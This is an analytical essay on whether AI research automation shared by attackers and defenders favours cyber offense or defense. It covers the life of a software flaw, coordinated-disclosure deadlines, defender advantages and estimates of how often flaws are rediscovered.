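# Offense and Defense When Attackers and Defenders Share the Same Research Automation

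## Attackers, defenders and the automation they share

The offense-defense balance compares the effort a successful attack takes with the effort needed to prevent it. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the idea in 1978 to assess how likely states are to fight. When attacking takes much less effort than defending, either side has more reason to strike. On land the defender usually has the advantage, and by a common rule of thumb an invading army needs three times the defender's numbers. Many people believe the attacker has the advantage in computer networks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed the literature on this question and found that scholars lean toward that view but don't all agree.

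AI systems now do a good part of the research that attackers and defenders depend on. A model that can read a program, spot a mistake in it and test what the mistake allows is useful to either side. Shared research automation means AI systems that both sides can use to do research, such as finding flaws or designing fixes. If both sides speed up, which one gains more?

Most of the evidence comes from software security, because attackers and defenders there already use the same kinds of automation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations, and that software companies use similar models to look for their own mistakes. Lohn took nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, asked how AI would change each,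 and concluded that no single answer holds across the whole field. Lohn also thought it more useful to ask which side AI helps more than to ask which side is ahead. The first question is also easier, because it can be answered without settling the second.

### Three measures that can disagree

People use "offense-defense balance" to refer to spending, damage, a state's power to coerce, and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable. For judging automation, the most useful measures are the cost of a successful attack, the number of successful attacks, and the total damage.

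The number of successful attacks equals the attackers' total spending divided by the cost of one success, and total damage equals that number times the average damage per success. In an invented example, attackers spend $1 million a year, and each success costs them $10,000 and does $50,000 of harm, so there are 100 successes and $5 million of damage. Automation then halves the cost of a success, so there are 200. The same automation helps victims notice intruders and restore their systems, so the average harm falls to $20,000 and the total to $4 million. Offense has gained as measured by the cost and number of successes, but defense has gained as measured by total damage.

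Successful attacks can also become more common even as each one becomes more expensive. If the cost per success doubles but newcomers triple the attackers' total spending, the number of successes rises from 100 to 150. The attacker's costs should also be compared with the defender's, because a defender loses ground if attacks become twice as expensive but prevention becomes four times as expensive.

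Public statistics rarely measure any of the three directly. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google's analysts counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, up from 78 in 2024. The count doesn't show how widely each flaw was used, which could be against a dozen phones or ten thousand companies. At least 18 of the 90 were probably or certainly used by firms that sell surveillance tools, whose customers may want only a few targets each. Cost is even harder to observe. Lohn cites estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

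### The life of one flaw

Thousands of organizations run a hypothetical server program to receive files from their customers. The sender states the length of each message at its start, and the program reserves that much memory. The programmer forgot to make the program check whether the stated length is true. A sender who gives a false length can make the program write past the end of the reserved memory and, with skill, make it carry out the sender's instructions. The missing check is a flaw, which is a mistake that an attacker could use. A flaw in software is also called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw.

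CERT/CC, a US coordination center for software flaws, divides the handling of a flaw into six phases in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from discovery to deployment of a fix. The table below starts earlier, when the code is written, and lists the attacker's options at each stage. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for the program, often an unpaid volunteer if the code is open source.

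| Stage | On the defending side | What an attacker can do at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Written | A programmer adds the faulty code, and reviewers miss the mistake. | Nothing yet, since nobody knows of the flaw. Each new installation adds a future target. |
| Found | A researcher or a model notices that the check is missing. | Find the same flaw independently and start work on an exploit. |
| Confirmed | The finder shows that a false length really does corrupt memory. Before that, the report is only a candidate finding. | Try an exploit on a private copy of the program. If it works, that is confirmation enough. |
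| Reported | The finder tells the maintainer in private, and the maintainer checks the claim again. | Attack, if already in possession of the flaw. Otherwise keep searching, or steal the report. |
| Patched | The maintainer writes and tests a change that adds the check. | In an open-source project, read the change as soon as it appears in the public code. |
| Released | The maintainer publishes the new version, usually with a security notice. | Compare the old version with the new one, see what changed, and build an exploit from that. |
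| Installed | Each organization tests the new version and puts it on its own machines. | Attack every machine that still runs the old version. |

Until a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day. The term has competing meanings, so zero-day statistics depend on which one is used. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three for the flaw alone: neither the maker nor the public knows of it; it becomes public before the maker knows; it becomes public before a fix is available. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Its yearly count therefore omits zero-days that attackers have not used or whose use nobody has detected.

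After the patch comes out, the flaw is an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still present wherever users have not installed the new version. Attacks may be more numerous at this stage than while the flaw was secret. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, recount an older study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those early attacks lasted 312 days on average. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and flaws that somebody already attacks are hardly typical. But the increase is easy to explain, because only a few groups knew about the flaws before disclosure and anyone could read about them afterward.

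The last row of the table, installation delay, involves the most people. This is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system, which Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the "patch gap". The delay can have several stages because products contain other makers' code. A phone company has to adopt the chip maker's patch before its customers can get it, and Willis (2025), writing for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, pointed out that a flaw isn't fixed for the customer until the update is on the device. Some machines never get the patch. CERT/CC describes "forever day" flaws, where the maker has ended support or gone out of business, or the owner has decided not to install the patch. Owners may make this choice more often for safety-critical systems, where any change carries risk.

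### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

A finder who means no harm has to decide whom to tell. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes two older practices. Under direct disclosure, the finder and the software's maintainer negotiated in private, and possibly nobody else heard of the flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder published everything, sometimes without warning the maintainer. The normal practice now is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer in private and publishes later, usually after a fixed period. This gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw but doesn't let them ignore the report. CERT/CC has acted as a go-between in such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

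Ninety days became the usual deadline for fixing a reported vulnerability before its details were published. Google Project Zero (2019) published the best-known version of this policy, which by 2021 also gave users time to install the fix. If the maker released a fix within 90 days, the details became public 30 days after the fix. If not, they became public on day 90. A fix on day 20 therefore led to publication on day 50, and a fix on day 85 led to publication on day 115.

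In November 2026 two organizations that report many flaws decided this was too slow. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) names two assumptions behind the old period: that fixes move at human speed, and that a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw independently, known as a collision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses them to search for flaws, says neither holds today and that it sees more collisions as models improve. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will allow 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others. Flaws under active attack keep their existing seven-day limit. Project Zero has moved to a flat 90 days from the report, regardless of when the fix arrives, and Silvanovich announced a cut to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The flat rule is not always stricter, since the flaw repaired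 on day 20 now stays private until day 90.

The two policies differ over severity. Silvanovich rejects basing deadlines on it, because a flaw's severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that an attacker will discover it. This is correct about discovery, but Anthropic's shorter limit for severe flaws still makes sense for limiting damage, since an attacker who finds the same flaw can do more harm if it is severe.

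Shorter deadlines increase the risk that the finder will publish a flaw before the maintainer has repaired it, exposing it to every attacker. Software makers told Project Zero that shortening the deadline immediately would have this effect while they were still improving their processes. They added that staff would rush to fix flaws with deadlines before worse ones without them, and that some makers might stop trying. Whether a shorter period protects people depends mostly on how often an attacker finds the same flaw during the private period and how often the maintainer runs out of time.

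### What counts as the same automation

Attackers and defenders have the same automation when they can use the same model or equally capable ones. Both may pay for the same commercial service, although its owner can refuse requests and close accounts. Or both may download the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can run on private machines without those controls.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested models on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the company network, it got only as far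 as a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The later GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They wrote five months after their employer, Anthropic, announced the first model that could do so.

"Equal ability" is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy changes over time. While only selected defenders have the stronger model, as in Anthropic's early-access program Project Glasswing, attackers and defenders do not yet share the same automation. In addition, AISI's tests measure how well models attack networks without active defenders, and two models that break in equally well may not write equally good patches.

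Attackers and defenders using identical models would still be in different positions, most obviously because their computing budgets differ. A well-funded gang can get much more work out of the same model than a volunteer maintainer can. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 12, 22 or 840 attempts respectively, though the cheapest model also made less progress.

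Attackers and defenders can also differ in their access to source code. A company that keeps its code secret can give it to a model, while outsiders have to work from the finished program. The company has no such advantage with open-source software, which everyone can read, and it can lose the advantage if its secret code is stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group described intruders who targeted companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws.

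The law constrains defenders more than criminals, who ignore it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the company's searches to open-source software and to closed software that it has authorization to test. Attackers can also tolerate more failure, since an exploit that fails nine times in ten may still be worth having, while a patch that breaks one server in ten is not. Defenders do have the authority to change a system, but that authority is divided among them. A hospital, for example, usually relies on a software maintainer to write and release a patch, which the hospital must then install on its own servers.

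Some defenders may not have the automation at all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, missing infrastructure or another country's export decision can cut them off while their attackers keep access. It also warns that poorly funded organizations with old systems cannot make use of AI defenses even when these are available.

### Why one stage is not enough

The most common error is to judge the balance between offense and defense from a single stage. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Someone who looks only at finding flaws could call that a victory for defense, or they could call it a disaster because attackers can run similar searches.

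Judging defense by the speed of a single stage can mislead. Suppose a maintainer needs 30 days to write a patch, a hospital needs another 60 to install it, and an attacker who learns of the flaw from the patch needs 20 days to build an exploit. The hospital is open to attack for 40 days. Now suppose shared automation cuts both writing the patch and building the exploit to one day, while the hospital still takes 60 days to install the patch. The flaw is gone after 61 days instead of 90, but the hospital is open to attack for 59 days instead of 40. If the attacker had already found the flaw independently, the same speed-up would have helped the hospital.

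Gaps in the available records make this mistake more likely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation in one large public database. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them and a patch for 15.7%, but they could not find the date when the maker learned of the flaw for any of them. Few real flaws can be followed through every stage, and the stages with good dates get most of the attention.

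The assessment has to take the stages in turn and then combine them. It starts with the advantages that remain when both sides have equal tools, including the defender's dilemma, the claim that an attacker needs one success while a defender must stop every attempt. It then considers the supply of flaws and whether defenders could ever exhaust it. After that, it follows the life of a flaw through finding it, repairing it, the time from disclosure to attack, and installing the fix. The effect of both sides speeding up can be calculated only after all of these steps. The assessment ends by testing whether the result also holds for provably secure software, cryptography and biology.

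## Which advantages remain when the tools are equal

Suppose a company has 200 machines, and each has a 99.5% chance of withstanding a certain attack. If the machines fail independently, the chance that all 200 withstand it is about 37%. This arithmetic is behind the defender's dilemma, and it still applies when both sides have the same model, because the attacker can try all 200 machines and the company has to protect every one.

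Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) made an early case that AI will reverse the defender's dilemma. The company traced the attackers' lead to three causes. First, engineers built the internet's core protocols to move data reliably but did little to check who sent it. Second, software grew in layers that hide its complexity from the people who run it. Third, attackers have structural advantages, since most organizations worth attacking have no IT staff, and a flaw that only the attacker knows can stay useful for years. Google expected AI to make complex systems understandable and to give every small organization something like a security expert. Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2024 that defenders would gain a significant advantage within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

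An older study, RAND's *The Defender's Dilemma*, treats the problem as one of cost. RAND, a US research organization, interviewed chief security officers, studied the products they can buy, and examined how software quality relates to the discovery of flaws. It then modeled how an organization's choices affect the cost of dealing with attacks. On this view, a company can accept some break-ins if preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

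*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers strike only when they expect the profit to exceed the cost. Suppose an attempt costs $2,000 and a success pays $50,000. At a 5% chance of success, the expected payoff is $2,500, so the attacker goes ahead. If better defenses cut the chance to 3%, the expected payoff falls to $1,500 and the attacker gives up. But if automation then halves the cost of an attempt, attacking is profitable again, and the defender has to push the chance below 2%. Guo and colleagues expect that some defenders with tight budgets will drop certain protections instead. Whether defenders can afford the extra protection depends on the advantages they keep when attackers have the same tools.

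### The defender controls the code

A software maker can search its code before release, and any flaw it removes then never reaches an attacker. After release, one patch removes a flaw for every user who installs it. Google argued from its own experience that finding and publishing flaws makes products safer over time, and concluded that models that find flaws would help defenders more than attackers. Its evidence on repair was thin in 2024, when its Gemini model had fixed 15% of the bugs found by some of its automatic testing tools, producing hundreds of patches.

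A better precedent comes from before AI, when Microsoft stopped 8,500 employees from working on new Windows features and spent two months retraining them to design secure software, according to an article in Lawfare. Vulnerability fell across the whole system, and no attacker could have prevented that. Attackers then relied more on deceiving people. Control of the code protects only against attacks that need a flaw in it, not against an employee giving away a password. AI models don't always need a flaw in the code either. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

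Attackers and defenders can have identical abilities and still differ in authority, because the power to send every customer a patch is very useful to a software maker but not to an attacker. Guo and colleagues argue that defensive tools also work for attackers at each stage of the defender's work. A program that finds flaws for a maker can find them for a thief. A model that can demonstrate a flaw for the maintainer has done part of the work of building an exploit, and one that can install patches automatically could install malware. These points are true, but they establish only that both sides share the automation.

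Their point about slow repair is stronger. Attackers can build an exploit from the patch itself, so the ability to fix a flaw once for everyone helps defenders much less where the patch takes months to install.

Repairs can also be too narrow. Google noted that more than 40% of the zero-days it discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws. A maintainer can have a model look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program before releasing the patch. This is an advantage only if the maintainer uses it, because an attacker who reads the patch can run the same search afterward.

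Guo and colleagues also hypothesize that the two sides may find different flaws, because a model's output varies from run to run. A defender could then search harder than the attacker and still miss the flaws the attacker finds. Anthropic's observation that separate searches find the same flaw more often as models improve counts against this hypothesis. How far the hypothesis holds depends on how many flaws there are to find.

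### The intruder has to stay hidden

Getting in is usually only the start of an attack. An intruder who wants a customer database may have to map the network, secure a way back in, and move from the first machine to the one with the data. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco argues that this reverses the defender's dilemma. Once inside, the intruder has to avoid every alert, because the defender needs only one successful intervention to stop the attack. Bianco was writing for Splunk, which sells monitoring software, but the argument doesn't depend on that affiliation.

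Suppose an intruder needs ten actions to reach a database, and each has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If better detection raises the chance of an alarm to 20% per action, that chance falls to about 11%.

Guo and colleagues answer that attackers can repeat or adjust a failed attack. With ten independent tries, even the attacker who faces the better detectors has a 68% chance of getting through at least once. But the tries stop being independent when the defender learns from them. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a report on an expert panel, notes that every attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the method and block it. This limits how far an attacker will want to scale up. If the company closes the route after the first alarm, the attacker has to find a new one before trying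 again. Attackers can fail repeatedly with little consequence mainly against victims who don't watch their networks or don't react to what they see.

Monitoring a network produces false alarms that staff must check. A network that records a million events a day, with one false alarm per 1,000 events, produces 1,000 false alarms every day. If staff make the detectors less sensitive, more intruders get through. Automation can reduce both kinds of error at once. Google reported that a small text-processing model raised spam detection in Gmail by 38% and cut false positives by more than 19%. Those gains were over an older filter, though, and an attacker who has the same type of detector can test attacks against it before using them.

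Defenders may have training data that attackers lack. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes security vendors that hold huge records of activity from their clients' networks and can train detection models on them. Two sides that start with the same general model could therefore end up with detectors of different quality. The vendors and the largest organizations benefit first, while a small company benefits only if it buys the service.

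The defender can also slow the intruder down. Guo and colleagues expect more use of decoys, which look like vulnerable systems and waste the attacker's resources. A network can limit login attempts, require a second person's approval for a large transfer, or make a new account wait an hour before it can open sensitive files. A one-hour wait hardly matters to a human intruder who needs three weeks, but it extends an attack that a model could otherwise finish in ten minutes to seventy. It also gives the defender's own automation an hour to work. Legitimate users have to wait too, and if the delays are too long, staff will look for ways around them.

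Few tests of attacking models capture any of this. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues conclude in the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that models' abilities have outgrown the simpler test settings and that useful tests probably need active defenders. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A high score on an undefended network mostly measures a model's ability to break in and move around when it doesn't need to hide.

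### Reliability, approval and skill

A failed exploit hurts an attacker less than a faulty patch hurts a defender. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that attackers can adopt unreliable tools early, while defenders need checks that usually involve people.

This advantage should shrink as models improve. Suppose a tool's failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. The attacker's success rate rises only from 90% to 99.9%, while the defender's tool goes from too unreliable to run unattended to one that might be acceptable. Guo and colleagues wrote in early 2025, when the highest score they cited on a standard test of ordinary programming problems was 71.7%. Their argument weakens to the extent that it rested on technical errors.

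Defenders will still need approval to act, even with better models. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A bank with a tested patch may still need agreement from the people who run the affected service before installing it, whereas a criminal gang can attack without their agreement.

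The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* likewise forecasts a near-term advantage for attackers that investment and cooperation could later reverse. Its reasoning fits Chismon's: finding flaws, building exploits and deceiving people are tasks that compress easily into fewer steps, while defenders also have to monitor systems, check alerts and coordinate the response across teams.

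Google responds to the shortage of skilled defenders by arguing that AI helps beginners most. It reasons that every malicious actor already has some ability, while many small organizations have no security knowledge, so spreading expertise must help defenders more. But the claim about malicious actors covers only current attackers. People who would attack if they knew how are also beginners, and according to the RAND study's title, AI agents put offensive operations within their reach.

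The second half of Google's argument assumes that small organizations can act on the advice. Those with old software and few staff often cannot, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that they face more attacks as AI replaces the skilled human labor that used to limit attackers. A small clinic can learn from a model that its scanner runs an outdated operating system, but it may have neither the money for a new scanner nor a supplier who will update the old one. The argument works better when a cloud company handles the security work. The clinic's email provider, for example, can improve its own defenses for every customer without asking them to do anything.

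In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), the security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier warned that AI agents can link the stages of an attack and carry them out at the speed and scale of computers. If so, the number of skilled hackers no longer limits the number of sophisticated attacks. They also expected defenders to benefit later from continuously and automatically finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The change matters least for attackers who were never short of skilled hackers. A member of the Golden Gate Institute's panel noted that state groups can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, and that they are limited by their intelligence about the target.

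These arguments predict a rise in attacks before defenders catch up. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates in the preceding months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is weak evidence against a large immediate gain for attackers, because victims may take months to notice an intrusion and the new patches give attackers more material to study.

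### Equal access is not equal power

Attackers and defenders have different amounts of computing power even when they use the same model. Guo and colleagues note that large organizations usually have far more than individual attackers. How much this difference matters depends on how hard the flaw is to find.

Suppose each run of a model has a fixed, independent chance *p* of finding a certain flaw, and the attacker can do 200 runs while the defender can do 2,000. The chance of finding the flaw in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

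| Chance of finding the flaw in one run | Attacker, 200 runs | Defender, 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 18% |
| 0 (beyond the model's ability) | 0 | 0 |

The tenfold budget helps a lot with the hard flaw and not at all with the other two. Once a model has found nearly every flaw it can, further runs mostly find the same ones. Both sides then know about the same flaws, and the defender's extra computing would be better used for writing and testing patches.

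A defender with a larger total budget can still be outspent on a single program. If a company spends $1 million searching 1,000 programs, or $1,000 on each, an attacker with $50,000 can spend it all on one program and outspend the company there by fifty to one. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raises the concern that if strong results require expensive runs, defenders may be unable to cover everything they own, and the economics that favor human attackers will continue with AI.

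Suppose a company spends $1,000 searching each of its programs for flaws, and an attacker with the same model spends $50,000 on just one of them. The company benefits if there is a limit to what the model can find. If $1,000 is enough to find nearly all the flaws the model could ever find in a program, the attacker's other $49,000 buys very little. If the model keeps finding new flaws as spending rises, the attacker can choose any program and find flaws the company missed. Whether the model reaches a limit also determines how the balance changes as both sides invest more, a problem that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have studied in theory.

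When the model suddenly improves, searches can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and for a while neither side has looked for them. The side that can pay for a broad search in the first weeks then has an advantage, even if its extra computing was of little use the month before.

### Turning knowledge into a fix

Attackers and defenders may both learn of a flaw that a model discovers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe worked out when such knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. They were considering whether researchers should publish, and they compared what publication adds for each side.

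Publication does little harm if the attacker would have learned the same thing anyway or lacks the skill to use it. The same two factors affect how much publication helps the defender, but someone must also have the resources to look for a solution, an effective solution must exist, and it must be possible to spread it at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws often have complete fixes that are easy to distribute. The remedy for a missing length check is obvious, and copying the corrected program takes little effort. A flaw in the physical design of a chip is harder to fix if the only complete remedy is to replace the chip. A new way to deceive people over the phone may have no complete remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that software's disclosure practices would suit their own field, because disclosure often favors defenders in software for reasons that don't hold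 everywhere.

Shared automation affects the parts of the test differently. It makes attackers more likely to learn of the flaw even if it is kept secret, which weakens the case for secrecy, and it makes them better at using what they learn. It also makes it easier for defenders to find a solution, but does much less to create one where none exists. Deploying a solution may be almost as hard as before if people have to shut down machines or replace equipment.

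### Forty-four effects and no single verdict

Lohn gives the broadest list of these arguments. The nine that favor defense include the defender's power to shape the network, observe it and recover after an attack, and the time attacks take. The nine that favor offense include the attacker's choice of victim, moment and goal, and the defender's bureaucracy and need for reliability. Lohn added 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had collected. Lohn then asked how AI would change each of these at several levels of ability, up to and beyond expert, and listed 44 effects.

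The effects fall into five groups, according to the summary by CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works:

- **The digital ecosystem.** AI makes it larger and more complicated, which gives defenders more to protect, though it may also reduce the number of network connections they have to monitor. AI parts can replace known human weaknesses and bring weaknesses of their own.
- **Hardening.** AI can do protective work that currently overwhelms defenders.
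- **Tactics.** These effects concern individual engagements between an intruder and a defender.
- **Incentives and opportunities.** Cheaper or more effective attacks could attract new attackers.
- **Conflict and crisis.** Greater speed and scale could change what states hope to gain from an attack.

Lohn rejects a single verdict because attackers and defenders have too many goals and too many ways to reach them. An automated search for weak victims greatly helps a thief who wants any company's money, but not a spy who wants one ministry's documents and has to get past that ministry's detectors. A single decision can also help both sides. A power company that replaces manual controls with AI may prevent operators' mistakes but may need those controls during an attack. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary, so counting how many of the 44 effects favor each side would not show which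 has the advantage.

According to the CSET summary, defenders can use their power to impose delays and gain more from AI than attackers do, but only if AI does the protective work reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and methods of attack. CSET considers this far from guaranteed.

Withers is more worried. In the CNAS account, AI has historically helped defenders by letting them quickly scale up their response to new threats. Future models could end this advantage if they are expensive to run, if they automate entire attacks, or if their unreliability hurts responsible users more than attackers who don't mind collateral damage. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that the automation of entire attacks has come closest to happening. The cost argument depends on how high the ceiling on ability is. The reliability argument should weaken as models make fewer mistakes,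 although the need for approval will remain.

| Advantage | Who holds it | What shared automation does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Needing only one success | Attackers | Enlarges it where attempts become cheap. Shrinks it where defenders learn from each failed attempt. |
| Choosing the victim and the moment | Attackers | Enlarges it, since a model can search many targets for the weakest. |
| Tolerating unreliable tools | Attackers | Shrinks it as models make fewer mistakes. |
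| Acting without approval | Attackers | Enlarges it, because technical work speeds up more than decisions do. |
| Searching code before release | Software makers | Enlarges it if they pay for a thorough search. |
| Fixing a flaw once for all users | Software makers | Enlarges it where users install patches quickly. Slow installation cancels much of the gain. |
| Watching the network for intruders | Defenders | Enlarges it if detection improves faster than evasion. |
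| Imposing delays | Defenders | Enlarges it, since a fixed delay takes up more of a fast attack. |
| Private data on past attacks | Security vendors and large organizations | Enlarges it, because they can train better detectors. |
| A shortage of skilled attackers | Defenders | Shrinks it, most of all against beginners. |
| A larger computing budget | Usually large organizations and states, on either side | Enlarges it for flaws that are hard to find. Shrinks it as the model nears the ceiling of its ability. |

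## Estimating whether the supply of flaws can run out

In 2014, the security specialist Bruce Schneier asked whether the flaws in software are sparse or dense. Geer (2015) explained the question in *The Undiscovered* by noting that removing one flaw from a program that has six takes away about a sixth of what an attacker could use, while removing one from a program that has 6,000 makes no measurable difference.

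When attackers and defenders share the same automation, who gains from a bigger search depends on whether the supply of flaws can run out. If flaws are sparse, both sides soon find the same ones. If they are dense, the two sides mostly find different ones, and doubling both searches gives the attacker about twice as many flaws that the defender has missed.

Specialists have disagreed for years about whether the supply of flaws can run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer's view that flaws are scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the world market in them. It also quotes Schneier, who thinks they are plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones helps a lot. The paper concludes that modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. Even if that is true, it may not matter much, because the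 remaining flaws could be few and too expensive to be worth finding.

The number of flaws found doesn't show how many are left. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* considers it settled that flaws are dense, and says AI models have confirmed this by finding thousands of zero-days in heavily audited code. But two thousand flaws spread over a thousand programs is an average of two per program, and the next search of each might find none.

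Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) proposes a third position, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. Flaws are sparse in programs that many people have searched hard, such as the Chrome browser and the encryption library OpenSSL, so each repair there improves security. But there is an enormous amount of other code, and it changes quickly. On this view, the supply can run out in one program but never in software as a whole. Running out of flaws in Chrome would help its users, but it would help less at a hospital that also runs forty programs nobody has examined.

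### Rescorla's case against looking

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) questioned whether searching for flaws and publishing them does any good. A patch reveals the flaw to every attacker, and attacks on unpatched machines follow. If the finder keeps quiet, those attacks happen only if someone else finds the flaw. If that person is an attacker, victims suffer secret attacks until the flaw becomes public, and then the attacks that follow disclosure as well.

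Let *p* be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_priv the harm from secret attacks, and C_pub the harm from public ones. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would cost $2 million and public ones $8 million, *p* has to exceed 80%. If users install patches so quickly that public attacks cost only $1 million, the threshold drops to one third. Rescorla thought *p* was small, because two people searching more or less at random through a large supply of flaws are unlikely to find the same one.

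Rescorla then tested whether the supply was shrinking, in which case people should find fewer flaws per quarter as a program ages. The data covered four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 known flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None of the four showed a statistically significant decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which biased the result toward depletion, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, meaning half the flaws would still be undiscovered after that time. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

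The weak point in estimating the supply of flaws from the rate of discovery is measuring how much effort went into the search. A steady rate could mean that the supply is endless, or that more and more people are searching a shrinking one. Rescorla acknowledged that his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was the quantity he was studying.

Ozment (2005) replied with cleaner data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. The operating system OpenBSD keeps a full history of its code, so Ozment could date when each flaw was added and removed. People had found 39 flaws in version 2.2 over 30 months. Of two statistical models that fitted the data, one estimated that about 4 flaws remained and the other about 11. Ozment warned that models that assume no depletion might fit too. A larger follow-up study with Stuart Schechter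 found that depletion began later and went more slowly than the first study had suggested, although the rate of reports in the old code did decline.

Both results may be right about the software they cover. OpenBSD's developers advertised its security and kept most of its code from version to version, and both practices make a supply of flaws more likely to run out.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

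Ozment also tested the claim that rediscovery is rare. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, two or three people had independently reported the flaw before the patch came out. The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report and the period before a patch was usually under three months. This refutes the assumption that rediscovery is negligible. It does not by itself refute Rescorla's conclusion, since 7.7% is well below 80%, or even one third. But the bulletins covered rediscovery during only a short part of each flaw's life, while the threshold applies to rediscovery over its whole life.

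Two studies in 2017 also estimated how often flaws are rediscovered. RAND examined a stockpile of zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and found that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days and 5.7% after a year, as CyberScoop reported. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% in its data on flaws in widely used products such as Chrome and Android. An earlier version, published in July and revised in October, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to Naked Security.

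| Study | Flaws examined | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with credited finders, 2002–2004 | 7.7% before the patch |
| RAND | A private stockpile of zero-days, 2002–2016 | 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Reported flaws in widely used software | 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

These figures measure different things. Many outsiders search Chrome and Android for flaws and report what they find, so collisions there are recorded. RAND could count a collision only if the second discovery became known. Its 5.7% is better read as a minimum, because it excludes any second attacker who found a stockpiled flaw and kept quiet.

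RAND's long-run figure also suggests that some flaws are harder to find than others. If outsiders had found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, they would have found 56% after 14 years, not 40%. They probably found the easier ones first.

Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened in the first month after the original disclosure. If that pattern still holds, most rediscoveries happen before even a 30-day disclosure deadline expires.

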